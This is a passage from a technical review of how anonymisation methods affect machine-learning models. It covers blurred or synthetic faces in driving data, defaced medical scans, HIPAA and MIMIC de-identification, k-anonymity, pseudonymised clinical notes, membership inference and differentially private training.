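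This can't explain why Zhou and Beyerer found losses on Cityscapes when Hukkelås and Lindseth found almost none. The tasks differ, and a score based on every pixel may reflect damage around the head that barely changes the outline of a whole person. Zhou and Beyerer also found that models given higher-resolution images were more sensitive to anonymisation, which makes sense because these models receive more of each blurred face. A team that later switches to a sharper camera should therefore repeat its test.

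Mirlach and colleagues fine-tuned detectors already trained on COCO, where the people have sharp faces. Because these detectors had already learned what faces look like, a null result doesn't show that a model could learn about people from blurred images alone.

Random variation between runs can also hide a small loss. One of Mirlach and colleagues' detectors varied by about a point between runs on the original images, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a half-point loss. Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that two options are equivalent, which requires a separate test.

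The effect of model size is unsettled. Zhou and Beyerer found larger models more robust to anonymised training data, as did Lee and You. Hukkelås and Lindseth found the opposite on COCO and no clear pattern on Cityscapes.

*Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization Using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zwick, Klemp and colleagues, 2024) contradicts the other results more directly. They blurred whole bodies in the Cityscapes training images, tested on the original images, and measured how well the predicted area for people overlapped the true area, where 1 is perfect. Blurring raised the overlap from 0.836 to 0.898 for people and from 0.443 to 0.69 for riders, while masking the same bodies cut the score for people to 0.006. It is hard to see how destroying detail could improve the score for riders by more than half, and Zwick and colleagues offer no explanation. A weak baseline run or a very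 light blur seems more likely than a real benefit, so this result is not a good reason to choose body blurring.

### Close pedestrians, gaze and intention

The reassuring results mostly concern distant people, but a car most urgently needs to detect the people directly in front of it. The width of a face in pixels is roughly

f · w / z,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, w is the real width of the face and z is its distance. With f = 2,000 and w = 16 centimetres, a face is 8 pixels wide at 40 metres and 64 pixels wide at 5 metres. Blurring hardly changes the first and obliterates the features of the second.

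Close pedestrians are also rare in most recordings, so errors in detecting them barely affect an average. If 2 percent of the pedestrians in the test data were within 5 metres, and blurring raised the miss rate for them from 5 to 25 percent, the overall miss rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily pass for random variation. None of the street-scene studies reports results by distance. The nearest substitute is Hukkelås and Lindseth's COCO scores by object size, which are concerning.

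Besides detecting pedestrians, a car has to predict whether they are about to step into the road, and knowing whether they have seen the car helps. Zwick and colleagues write that blurring destroys information about viewing direction. Alibeigi and colleagues write that their synthetic faces preserve a pedestrian's line of sight, but they tested only object detection in 2D images and state that the effect on other tasks is unexplored.

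Buettner and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They ran an existing keypoint model on the original images, treated its output as correct, and checked how well the model reproduced that output on anonymised images. On their own recordings, the score for head keypoints was 22.1 with blurred heads and 69.7 with synthetic heads. On PP4AV, the scores were 11.7 and 54.2, and the typical error in head direction was 9.9 degrees with blurred heads and 4.4 degrees with synthetic heads.

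Synthetic heads do better on these figures, but Buettner and colleagues did not train a model on the anonymised images, so the benefit for training is an inference. Head direction also only roughly indicates where the eyes are looking. A generator can match the head's pose but still paint eyes looking at the car when the real pedestrian was looking at a phone. A model trained to predict intention from such images would learn from false evidence, which could be worse than learning from blurred images.

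In video, a generator that processes each frame separately may give the same person a slightly different face from one frame to the next. Buettner and colleagues reduce this by assigning each tracked person one synthetic reference face, but they say identity and fine detail can still change between frames. A model that tracks people over time may learn from those changes.

### When the deployed system also receives anonymised images

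Some systems work with anonymised images after deployment too. Chen and colleagues studied one that helps police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg check documents by finding similar ones in closed cases. Data protection rules require the police to anonymise a closed case before storing it.

The researchers measured how closely the results after anonymisation matched the most similar 5 percent of images returned for each original query, with 100 meaning a perfect match. With the most thorough anonymisation of the police documents, the original model scored 65.7 after pixelation, 50.8 after blurring and 43.2 after masking. For celebrity portraits the order was the same, at 73.2, 67.3 and 31.0. For a public collection of scanned documents, blurring scored highest, but its score fell from 85.4 to 50.5 when all the detected text was hidden instead of a quarter of it, which is a reason to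 hide no more than necessary.

Retraining the model on anonymised images usually made its results less like the original ones. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison is biased, because the original model also defined the correct answers. In a separate task without that bias, classifying people in blurred portraits as men or women, a model trained on blurred portraits was right 93.4 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for the original model. Training on anonymised images can therefore help when the deployed system will receive images anonymised in the same way, but this result doesn't show that it helps a car with an unblurred camera feed.

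### How much identity remains

An anonymised image can still identify someone, and a method may preserve a lot of useful detail because it leaves the person recognisable. Buettner and colleagues tested this with face-recognition software that tried to match each altered face to its original. The software matched about half the faces after a light blur. It matched 4.0 percent on their recordings after their own, stronger blur, and 6.2 percent after synthetic replacement. They also tested their reproduction of LDFA, an earlier method that generates synthetic faces. LDFA scored far better than theirs on keypoints, but the software matched 64.9 percent of the faces. LDFA had missed some of those faces, but the rate was still 57.8 percent among the faces it had replaced.

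This attack is severe because it assumes that the attacker already has the original frames. Buettner and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, matching each face to an unaltered image of the same person from five frames later. The software matched 2.5 percent of blurred faces and 6.8 percent of synthetic ones, compared with 0.8 percent expected from guessing. It matched only 18.6 percent of even the unaltered faces because they were small, so these results are less informative about how well the methods would protect larger faces.

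Zwick and colleagues found a similar trade-off for whole bodies. Their generator starts from a partly erased version of the original person, which helps preserve pose and lighting. In one experiment, a detector trained on the anonymised images was as good at finding people as one trained on the originals. But on Market-1501, a standard collection for recognising people across cameras, software still identified 67.8 percent of the people after anonymisation. The rate was 94.4 percent on the original images, 40.8 percent with an older generator, DeepPrivacy2, and about 13 percent with blurring or masking.

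The ranking changed on a second collection, LaST, where DeepPrivacy2 allowed only 3.4 percent of matches and blurring allowed 21.6 percent. A team should therefore measure re-identification on its own images and with more than one attack. Stenger, Busse and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Impact of Face Anonymization Methods on Computer Vision Tasks* that the re-identification risk stayed high for every face anonymization method they tested. Hiding the face also leaves clothing, body shape and, in video, gait visible. Hukkelås and Lindseth decline to claim that any of the methods they studied guarantees privacy.

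### Labelling before or after blurring

Blurring training images before they are labelled may hide details the labeller needs to see. Sharma and colleagues gave 565 students the original traffic-camera frames so that they could label small objects and distinguish 14 types of vehicle, and blurred faces and plates only after the labelling was complete. Buettner and colleagues instead recommend anonymising before labelling, sharing or training, so that fewer people see the personal data.

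Labelling images before anonymising them usually gives more accurate labels, but the labels may describe details that the published image no longer shows. If a labeller marks a pedestrian as looking at the car and software then blurs the face, training penalises the model for missing a gaze it cannot see. Synthetic replacement can make a label wrong. The COCO labels give the positions of the eyes and nose in the original photographs, but the generator that Hukkelås and Lindseth used was not given those positions. They suggest this mismatch as one reason why synthetic faces still reduced performance by 4.6 points.

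Labelling images after anonymising them ensures that the labels match what is visible. But labellers may overlook a small person whose head is blurred, and the detector then learns to treat that person as background. For a safety-critical detector, this is probably a worse error than a label that doesn't match what is visible.

Neither group compared the two orders on the same images. A team could do so cheaply by having one set of people label a few hundred images before blurring and another set label them afterwards, then comparing which people, keypoints and vehicle types each set missed at each distance. If the difference is large, a small authorised group could label the originals inside a secure system. After anonymisation, the team should check the labels that depend on altered regions and mark the unreadable ones as unknown, so that it can ignore them during training.

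### Removing faces from MRI and CT scans

MRI and CT scans of the head record the skin as well as the tissue beneath it, so ordinary software can display the person's face in three dimensions. In *Changing the Face of Neuroimaging Research* (2021), Schwarz and colleagues used face-recognition software to match head MRI scans from 157 volunteers to photographs. The software matched 97 percent of the scans correctly.

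Defacing software usually aligns each scan with a standard head on which the face is already marked, then deletes or distorts the matching part of the scan. Schwarz and colleagues developed a program that instead replaces the face with an average one, so that the scan keeps the general shape of a head. Face recognition still succeeded on 28 to 38 percent of scans defaced with three popular programs, and on about 30 percent of scans processed with theirs. Their program had the smallest effect on brain measurements in more of the tested analysis systems than any other program did, although the differences were modest.

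Removing the face from a scan can change measurements of the brain because the measuring software rarely processes only the brain. It may first align the whole head with a template, correct uneven brightness across the scan, and separate the brain from the skull. A missing face can disturb any of these steps.

In *Facing Privacy in Neuroimaging* (2020), De Sitter and colleagues applied three defacing programs to scans from people in an Alzheimer's study, people with multiple sclerosis and people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Automated analysis failed on up to 19 percent of the defaced scans, depending on the program and the patient group, compared with at most 2 percent of the originals.

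Where the analysis succeeded, agreement with the results from the original scans, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for the volume of multiple sclerosis lesions after one program but only 0.312 for tumour volume after another. Two of the three programs made tumours appear smaller on average. If a team uses such automated measurements as training labels, the model will learn to underestimate tumour size. If the team drops the scans on which analysis failed, it may also lose the patients with the most unusual anatomy.

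The risk is greater when the organ of interest lies near the face. Radiotherapy planners outline healthy organs so that the beam can avoid them, and in head and neck cancer these include the salivary glands beside and beneath the jaw. In *Segmentation Stability of Human Head and Neck Cancer Medical Images* (2023), Sahlsten and colleagues tested eight defacing programs on MRI scans from 55 patients with these cancers. Five of the programs produced no usable images. The researchers trained outlining models on the 29 scans that the other three had defaced successfully, then tested the models on original scans.

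They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their volumes. A perfect outline scores 1. The model trained on original scans scored 0.760, and models trained on defaced scans scored 0.742, 0.736 and 0.449. The defacing program that led to the lowest score had probably removed tissue the model needed to learn. Even the smaller losses could matter if they were concentrated along the edge of a gland close to the beam. An average over the whole volume would not reveal this.

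All three studies used MRI. CT scans show the skin just as clearly, but their brightness values follow a fixed physical scale, and a program designed for MRI may fail on them in other ways. A hospital that shares CT scans should repeat the comparison on its own data. It should also measure how far the deleted region is from every labelled organ or tumour, because deleting part of a labelled area removes part of the correct answer.

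### Choosing a method for the task

Blurring faces and number plates is usually enough for models that detect vehicles, signs or road damage, as long as blurs applied by mistake don't cover those objects. Solid masking is better for plates, since a vehicle detector rarely needs to read them. Body blurring is an option only if the model never has to recognise people, and even then cyclists need a separate check.

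Face blurring has only slightly worsened pedestrian detection in street scenes on average, and it hid identity slightly better than synthetic heads in Buettner and colleagues' tests. It is a reasonable choice if the team also tests on original images and reports the miss rate for close pedestrians. If that rate rises, synthetic faces are worth trying next. None of the evidence supports training a pedestrian detector on blurred or masked bodies, and synthetic bodies still make detection much worse in most tests.

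The case for synthetic faces is strongest for models that estimate pose or head direction, because blurring removes much of what they must learn. No anonymization method has enough evidence behind it for models that estimate gaze or intention. A team building such a model would do better to record volunteers who consent to the use of their unaltered faces, or to train on the original data inside a secure system.

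Pixelation and blurring preserved the results of searches over stored documents or images better than masking did, and which of the two worked better depended on the collection. In brain scans, replacing the face with an average one is preferable to deleting it, as long as measurements from the altered scans agree with those from the originals. When the tumour or organ being studied lies in the face, jaw or upper neck, leaving the scan intact and restricting who can use it is safer.

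## Removing identities from patient records and clinical text

A few ordinary details in hospital tables or doctors' notes can identify a patient. The US Department of Health and Human Services gives two estimates of this risk in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent. Making details coarser therefore protects people very well, but it also removes information about age, place and time that a medical model learns from.

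### The two HIPAA methods

HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law, no longer restricts the use of health records once a hospital or insurer has de-identified them by one of two methods.

Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the organisation must remove. Most of them, such as names, telephone numbers and account numbers, tell a model nothing useful about a patient's health. Three matter more:

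- Ages over 89 go into a single category, "90 or older".
- Dates of birth, admission, tests, discharge and death keep only the year.
- Postcodes keep their first three digits if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares those digits. Otherwise they become 000.

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. A record that gives a patient's occupation as former president of the state university fails this condition, even though occupation isn't on the list.

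The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with statistical expertise analyses the data, concludes that the intended recipient has only a very small chance of identifying anyone, and documents the reasons. For this method, HIPAA doesn't define "very small" numerically or list fields to remove, so an expert can keep precise ages by making locations coarser, or the reverse. This is usually the better method for a safety-critical model, because the team can tell the expert in advance which details its data requirements depend on. The expert must still meet the privacy standard, even if the model performs worse as a result. According to HHS, both methods leave some risk of identification.

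### Merged ages and shortened postcodes

Suppose 900 patients aged 90 to 94 have a 10 percent risk of dying after an operation, and 100 patients aged 95 or over have a 25 percent risk. If de-identification merges the two groups into one category, "90 or older", the average risk in that category is 11.5 percent. A model with no other information about age would estimate a 98-year-old's risk at less than half its true value.

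The number that stands for the merged group can also distort the other patients' ages. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a series of de-identified databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and researchers use it widely to build medical models. According to MIMIC's documentation, the third version, MIMIC-III, sets the age of patients over 89 to 300 at their first admission. A plot of the ages makes this obvious, but a team that normalises them without looking will distort everyone else's age. If 5 percent of patients have an age of 300, and the others average 62 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16, the standard deviation of the whole column is about 54. After normalisation, the gap between a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old is less than a third of what it would be without the 300s.

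MIMIC-IV instead records everyone over 89 as 91, according to its documentation. This avoids the distortion but is easier to miss, because 91 looks like a real age. *ETL Process for persons over age 89*, a forum discussion among people who work with health records, describes a scheme that is even harder to detect. Each time a patient would turn 90, the software moves her date of birth forward by a year, so her recorded age stays 89 for the rest of her life and looks the same as a true 89.

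In a hospital, a model trained on any of these data sets will receive real ages that were absent from its training data, such as 97. The simplest remedy is to apply the same merging in the deployed system and add a separate field that marks altered ages. Guessing the missing ages is less useful. *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* replaced the masked ages in MIMIC-III with random draws from the ages in an earlier version. The paper used these ages only to describe its patients, and its models did not take age as an input. If they had, the ages of the very oldest patients would have been noise.

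Shortened postcodes mostly affect people in sparsely populated places. HHS lists 17 three-digit prefixes that had to be replaced with 000, based on the 2000 census. They include parts of Wyoming and Nevada, where ambulance journeys can be long, and part of Manhattan, where they are short. Unless another field gives the state, a model can't distinguish between patients from these places.

### Shifted dates in the MIMIC databases

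Cutting every date to the year would make intensive-care records almost useless, because two blood tests taken an hour apart would look the same as two taken six months apart. MIMIC therefore shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200, so tests taken four hours apart stay four hours apart. But each patient has a different shift, so dates can't be compared between patients.

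How much date shifting hides depends on how the shift is chosen. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* states that its shifts preserve the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season. A model can therefore learn from MIMIC-III that pneumonia is more common in winter, but not that one winter was much worse than the next. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a random shift measured in days, which scrambles weekdays and seasons unless someone chooses the shift to preserve them.

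In both versions, two patients who appear in intensive care on the same shifted date were not there together, so no model can learn that a cluster of infections on a ward raises the risk for the next patient. MIMIC-IV gives an approximate three-year period for each patient's care, but the latest period, 2020 to 2022, combines the weeks before COVID-19 reached Boston with the worst waves of the pandemic and the time after vaccination began.

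Unclear documentation can mislead people about what information de-identification has removed. *Examining the weekend effect across ICU performance metrics* used MIMIC-III to compare patients admitted at weekends with those admitted on weekdays. In a letter titled *Caution should be taken when using electronic health record database*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) objected that nobody could identify a weekend after the dates had been shifted. They were wrong about MIMIC-III, which keeps weekdays, but their objection would be reasonable for a database that shifts dates by an arbitrary number of days. The weekend study had a different limitation, which was acknowledged in the paper. Without real years, the researchers couldn't check whether outdated care from the early 2000s had influenced the result.

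Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much hiding the year of care can matter. They obtained the real year for 21,877 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III and trained models on the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care. The hospital had replaced its record-keeping software in 2008, which changed the codes for measurements. The code for heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045, so a model trained to use code 211 had no data for that input in later records.

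Researchers who don't know the records' real years usually split the patients at random, so the training and test data both contain records from before and after the change. Tested this way, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Nestor and colleagues trained it only on earlier years and tested it on each following year, as a hospital would have to, its average score was 0.76. Its score in the worst year was 0.29 lower than in the first test year.

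The hospital's software change would have caused that fall even without de-identification, but de-identification prevented researchers from discovering the problem before a model reached patients. Once Nestor and colleagues knew about the problem, they largely fixed it by having experts group the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input. The largest fall shrank to 0.06, and the random split overstated performance by less than 0.02.

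Anyone with access to MIMIC-IV can use its three-year groups to run a rough version of this test, training on patients from 2008 to 2016 and testing on those from 2017 to 2019. This can't locate a change in practice to within a year. HIPAA's limited data set can provide finer detail because it may keep full dates, towns and complete postcodes. Under eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the recipient must sign a data use agreement and may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. A team that can't get this access can ask the hospital to run the test by year and return only the scores.

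De-identification rules for dates can also change labels. MIMIC-IV removes any date of death more than a year after the patient's last discharge, so a blank means the patient survived at least a year after that discharge. If a team building a five-year survival model reads the blank as "alive", it will label people who died in the second year as survivors.

### How k-anonymity removes rare patients

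An expert may also use k-anonymity, a rule that every combination of identifying traits in the data must be shared by at least k people. Software meets this rule by making traits coarser (generalisation) and deleting values or whole records (suppression). The invented table below applies k = 3 to eight patients, with ages generalised to ten-year bands and postcodes to three digits.

| Age | Sex | Postcode | Heart failure | Traits after generalisation | People who share them | Kept? |
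|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | F | 02134 | No | 30–39, F, 021 | 3 | Yes |
| 36 | F | 02138 | No | 30–39, F, 021 | 3 | Yes |
| 37 | F | 02139 | No | 30–39, F, 021 | 3 | Yes |
| 62 | M | 02131 | No | 60–69, M, 021 | 3 | Yes |
| 65 | M | 02138 | Yes | 60–69, M, 021 | 3 | Yes |
| 68 | M | 02139 | No | 60–69, M, 021 | 3 | Yes |
| 31 | M | 02554 | Yes | 30–39, M, 025 | 1 | No |
| 93 | F | 02554 | Yes | 90 or older, F, 025 | 1 | No |

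Suppression deletes a quarter of the patients, including two of the three with heart failure. Nobody under 60 in the remaining data has heart failure. In the earlier selection notation, s(x) is zero for every patient whose combination of attributes has fewer than k members, so reweighting cannot restore these patients.

The hospital could keep every patient's record by removing sex and postcode and using only two age bands, under 50 and 50 or over. Each band would contain four people. But the 93-year-old would have the same recorded traits as men in their sixties, and a model could tell her apart from them only by her clinical measurements.

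The rule also protects people less than it may appear to. Anyone who knows that a neighbour aged 34 is in the published table learns that she doesn't have heart failure, because all three women in her group have the same entry.

Anonymizing real data involves a similar tradeoff between deleting records and deleting detail. *An Open Source Python Library for Anonymizing Sensitive Data* applied k-anonymity to a stroke data set with ten identifying traits, allowing the software to delete up to 20 percent of records. Raising k from 2 to 10 increased the share of records deleted from 10.4 to 16.1 percent, and the number of traits erased entirely from two to six. The share of records deleted is therefore a poor measure of how much information a model loses.

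De-identification can change which associations are statistically significant even when it suppresses few values. *A proposed de-identification framework for a cohort of children* describes data from a Ugandan health facility, collected to build models for triaging sick children. The software suppressed only 1 percent of ages, and the overall age distribution barely changed, but the researchers had also replaced exact ages with bands. Age had a statistically significant association with hospital admission in the original data, but after de-identification the association was significant only for children aged three and older. A model trained on the banded data might therefore miss the effect of age in babies and toddlers.

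Anonymisation software may not warn of this. *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss*, which covers 719,387 stays at a hospital in Mannheim, notes that these tools report their own measures of lost information but not the distortions in later analyses. Some tools can at least train a model on the anonymised data, as *A comprehensive tool for creating and evaluating privacy-preserving biomedical prediction models* demonstrates with k between 5 and 25 on data sets of 120 to 1,473 records. Data sets this small are enough for a demonstration but not for judging safety, because a subgroup that makes up 3 percent of 120 patients has about four members, fewer than the lowest k. The most useful check is for the hospital to compare how often each serious outcome occurs among patients whose records were deleted and among those whose records it kept, before it loses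 access to the deleted ones.

### Deletion, tags and stand-ins in clinical notes

Identifiers in a table sit in known columns, but in a doctor's note they can appear anywhere, so de-identification software has to find them before it can remove them. It can then delete each one, replace it with a category tag, or pseudonymise it with a realistic substitute. The invented example below also shows over-removal, because the software has mistaken Parkinson's disease for a person's name.

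| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Anna Berg, 71, with Parkinson's disease, fell on 3 May. |
| Deletion | ___, 71, with ___ disease, fell on ___. |
| Category tags | NAME, 71, with NAME disease, fell on DATE. |
| Stand-ins | Eva Lind, 73, with Holm's disease, fell on 12 May. |

Stand-ins keep the text similar to the notes that a deployed model will read, which contain names and no tags. They also help hide any real name the software misses, because a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. But they make mistakes harder to notice. If the software wrongly replaces part of a disease's name, the result might pass for a rare disorder, such as "Holm's disease", whereas a blank would be obvious.

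Recall is the share of real identifiers that the software finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real identifiers. Low recall leaves patients' identities exposed, while software with low precision also removes medical information. Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, tested a system on notes that contained 15,201 identifiers. It missed 116 of them and wrongly flagged about 2,500 other items. People usually have lower recall. *De-identification of electronic health record using neural network* (Ahmed, Al Aziz and Mohammed, 2020) reports that 14 annotators who de-identified about 130 notes by hand found between 63 and 94 percent of identifiers.

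The 2,500 false detections were only about 1 percent of the words, but they were not random. The terms wrongly flagged as names included the St. Jude valve (an artificial heart valve), the Foley (a urinary catheter) and the Bruce Protocol (a treadmill test of the heart). A mechanical valve can require lifelong blood thinners, and a catheter left in place is a common source of infection, so a model that predicts bleeding or infection needs those words. Developers can protect them with a list of medical terms named after people, and should count how many of the listed terms de-identification removes from a sample of notes.

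Adapting de-identification software to one hospital can fix some errors but introduce others. Hartman and colleagues give the example of a note that refers someone to "Alzheimer's clinic". Standard software would treat "Alzheimer's" as a disease and keep it. Software adapted to a hospital where a Dr Alzheimer runs a clinic would correctly remove the name, but might then also remove the disease from other patients' notes. Without adaptation, software can miss identifiers written in local jargon. A model trained on one collection found only 76.6 percent of identifiers in another, largely because it didn't recognise abbreviations for hospital units.

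*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a de-identification process that favoured privacy. The developers ran two detection programs and replaced a word with three underscores if either program flagged it. This catches more identifiers than one program alone, but it also removes the words that either program flags by mistake. They also removed the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections from each discharge summary, because these carried a higher risk of identification and were, in their view, typically irrelevant to medical care. That view is debatable for Social History, where doctors usually record smoking, drinking and drug use. Without that section, a model meant to predict alcohol withdrawal would lose one of its best sources of information.

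Correctly detected identifiers can carry medical information too. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) used Swedish software that replaces a country with another on the same continent. If a patient develops a fever after visiting Ghana, malaria is a serious possibility. If the software changes Ghana to Morocco, which has no local malaria, in a malaria patient's record, the model learns from a case with a misleading travel history. The software also moves dates by one or two weeks. If it moves each date separately, an antibiotic can appear to precede the infection it treated.

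### Why studies of pseudonymised notes disagree

The largest losses come from models whose task is to find identifiers. According to Vakili and colleagues, Yeniterzi and colleagues trained such models on pseudonymised notes and tested them on unaltered ones. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The score fell from 0.862 with original training notes to 0.728 with pseudonymised ones. In a similar experiment by Berg and colleagues with Swedish notes, recall fell from 85 to 50 percent, which means software trained on pseudonymised notes would leave half of the identifiers in place. The drop was mainly in locations, care units and full dates.

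This is probably because stand-ins come from lists and follow tidy patterns, while real notes contain nicknames, abbreviations and misspellings. Hartman and colleagues reported an extreme case in a collection that used nonsense stand-ins such as "DALEJESC". A model trained on it found 97 percent of names in the same collection but only 54 percent in heart ultrasound reports from another.

De-identification does less harm when the task doesn't depend on the words it removes. Lothritz and colleagues tried several methods on eight tasks with non-medical text. All of them did slight harm, and stand-ins did the least. Berg and colleagues trained models to find medical terms in Swedish notes. Stand-ins again did the least harm, and deleting every sentence that contained an identifier did the most. De-identification had altered only about 1 percent of the medical terms, which explains why the models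 could still learn them.

Vakili and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison. They used BERT, a language model that first learns from a large body of text (pre-training) and then from labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). They trained 300 models on Swedish hospital notes, with either original or pseudonymised notes at each stage. They pseudonymised the notes with two programs of different quality. The table shows F1 scores for models trained on original notes at both stages and for those trained on pseudonymised notes at both.

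| Task | Original notes | Stand-ins, weaker program | Stand-ins, stronger program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding diagnoses and how certain they are | 0.686 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Finding medical terms | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.853 |
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| Judging the certainty of diagnoses in a whole note | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.733 |
| Detecting harmful drug reactions | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.205 |

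None of the pseudonymised models in the table was significantly worse than its counterpart trained on original notes. In the one notable loss elsewhere in the experiment, the score for finding diagnoses and their certainty fell from 0.686 to 0.639 when the researchers pre-trained a model on original notes and fine-tuned it on notes pseudonymised by the weaker program.

These results are encouraging, but they don't contradict Yeniterzi's, because Vakili and colleagues tested the pseudonymised models on pseudonymised notes. A hospital would have comparable conditions only if it also pseudonymised each live note before the model read it. If the model will read original notes, the team needs to test it on original notes. The result for harmful drug reactions, the task most obviously relevant to safety, deserves little weight because a score near 0.2 means the models performed badly with either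 kind of training data.

### What a trained model can still reveal

Removing every name from a note leaves the rest of the patient's story, which may be unique. A membership-inference attack exploits this to find out whether a model was trained on a note the attacker already has. The attacker removes the identifiers from the note, gives it to the model and checks how confident the output is, because models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on. If the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, a confident output can reveal that the person attended the clinic.

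Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, ran this attack on a model that assigns diagnosis codes, trained on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They measured the attacker's advantage, the share of training notes correctly flagged minus the share of other notes wrongly flagged. It was 0.47, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Halving the number of training notes and shortening each to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) reduced the advantage to 0.36, but the model's F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

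The risk posed by an advantage of 0.47 depends on what the attacker already suspects. Suppose the attack flags 60 percent of training notes and 13 percent of others. If the attacker tries it on 1,000 people, of whom 10 were in the training data, it flags 6 of them and about 129 others, so less than 5 percent of the flags are correct. If the attacker already thinks there is an even chance that a particular person was a patient, a flag raises that to about 82 percent. The risk is therefore greatest when an employer, relative or journalist already suspects that a particular person was a patient.

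An earlier study by Vakili and Dalianis found that such attacks worked about equally well on models trained with real and with pseudonymised text, and concluded that the attack is a poor way to measure the benefit of pseudonymisation. Sarkar and colleagues conclude instead that pseudonymisation does not protect against the attack. Both are right, because replacing names prevents a model from memorising the real ones but doesn't hide that a particular note was in the training data. Synthetic notes don't automatically solve this problem either. In Sarkar's tests, those that were nearly as useful as real notes raised similar privacy concerns.

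Models that generate text carry a further risk because they can reproduce passages they have memorised. Vakili and colleagues cite attacks that extracted such passages from GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The BERT models in their own study have just over 100 million parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the privacy of far larger systems. Johnson and colleagues, who developed MIMIC, ask researchers to treat any model derived from the data as sensitive and to share it only under the same agreement as the records. Other hospitals could adopt this cautious policy.

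## Protecting privacy with noise or synthetic records

Differential privacy limits the membership-inference attacks that can succeed even after a hospital has removed every name from its notes. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result or a trained model, and developers usually enforce it by adding random noise during training. This changes the training rather than the data, so it isn't preprocessing, but it can replace or supplement de-identification. It also weakens what a model learns from rare cases, much as deleting some of them would. Another option is to train on synthetic records, which a second model generates to resemble the real ones.

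### What epsilon measures

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Let D be a data set, D′ the same data set with one record added or removed, and M the training procedure. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard definition. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any set S of possible models,

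Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the finished model can depend on any one record. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, usually no more than one divided by the number of records.

If δ is ignored, access to the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73 percent certain if ε is 1, but 99.97 percent certain if ε is 8. The attacker's advantage can be at most (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 when ε is 1. Sarkar and colleagues achieved 0.47 against a model trained without this protection, so even a strict setting would only just rule out an attack as good as theirs. These figures are upper limits, and real attacks often fall well short of them.

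Training again on the same records weakens the privacy guarantee. If a hospital releases one model with an ε of 1 and another with an ε of 3, both trained on the same records, the combined ε can reach 4. Running a finished model on new patients does not increase this total. The guarantee also often applies to each image rather than each patient, so an ε of 2 per image can mean an ε of 8 for a patient with four X-rays in the data.

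### How private training works

The usual method modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. For each small batch of examples, the software does the following:

1. It computes each example's gradient g, a list of numbers that gives the direction and strength of the correction this example calls for.
2. It clips each gradient, shortening any that is longer than a limit C. The result is g · min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length.
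3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size.
4. It uses the result to adjust the model slightly.

Clipping prevents any single example from shifting the sum by more than C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a shift of that size. The procedure does not distinguish a patient's private details from a medically important pattern that only this patient shows, so the noise obscures both.

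In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the effect on images of handwritten digits. They made the digit 8 rare by cutting its training images from 5,851 to 500. A model tends to make larger errors on rare examples, and larger errors produce longer gradients. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient was 12 long for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. If individual images had gradients of these lengths, clipping them to a length of 1 would remove eleven-twelfths of an 8's effect on the model, but less than two-thirds of another digit's.

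The noise adds to the damage. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, compared with about 28 of each common digit. The amount of noise is the same for every digit, so it obscures the combined effect of two or three 8s far more than that of 28 images of a common digit.

Ordinary training gave 97 percent accuracy on the 8s and 99 percent on the 2s. Either clipping or noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93 percent. Together, at an ε of 6.23, they reduced it to 77 percent, while accuracy on the 2s fell only to 98 percent. Training for longer did not close the gap.

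Giving rare examples extra weight, the usual remedy for imbalance, works poorly in private training. If developers apply the weight before clipping, clipping removes much of it. If they apply it afterwards, a single example can exceed the limit that the privacy guarantee depends on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore conclude that such methods can't be directly combined with private training.

### What it costs on medical data

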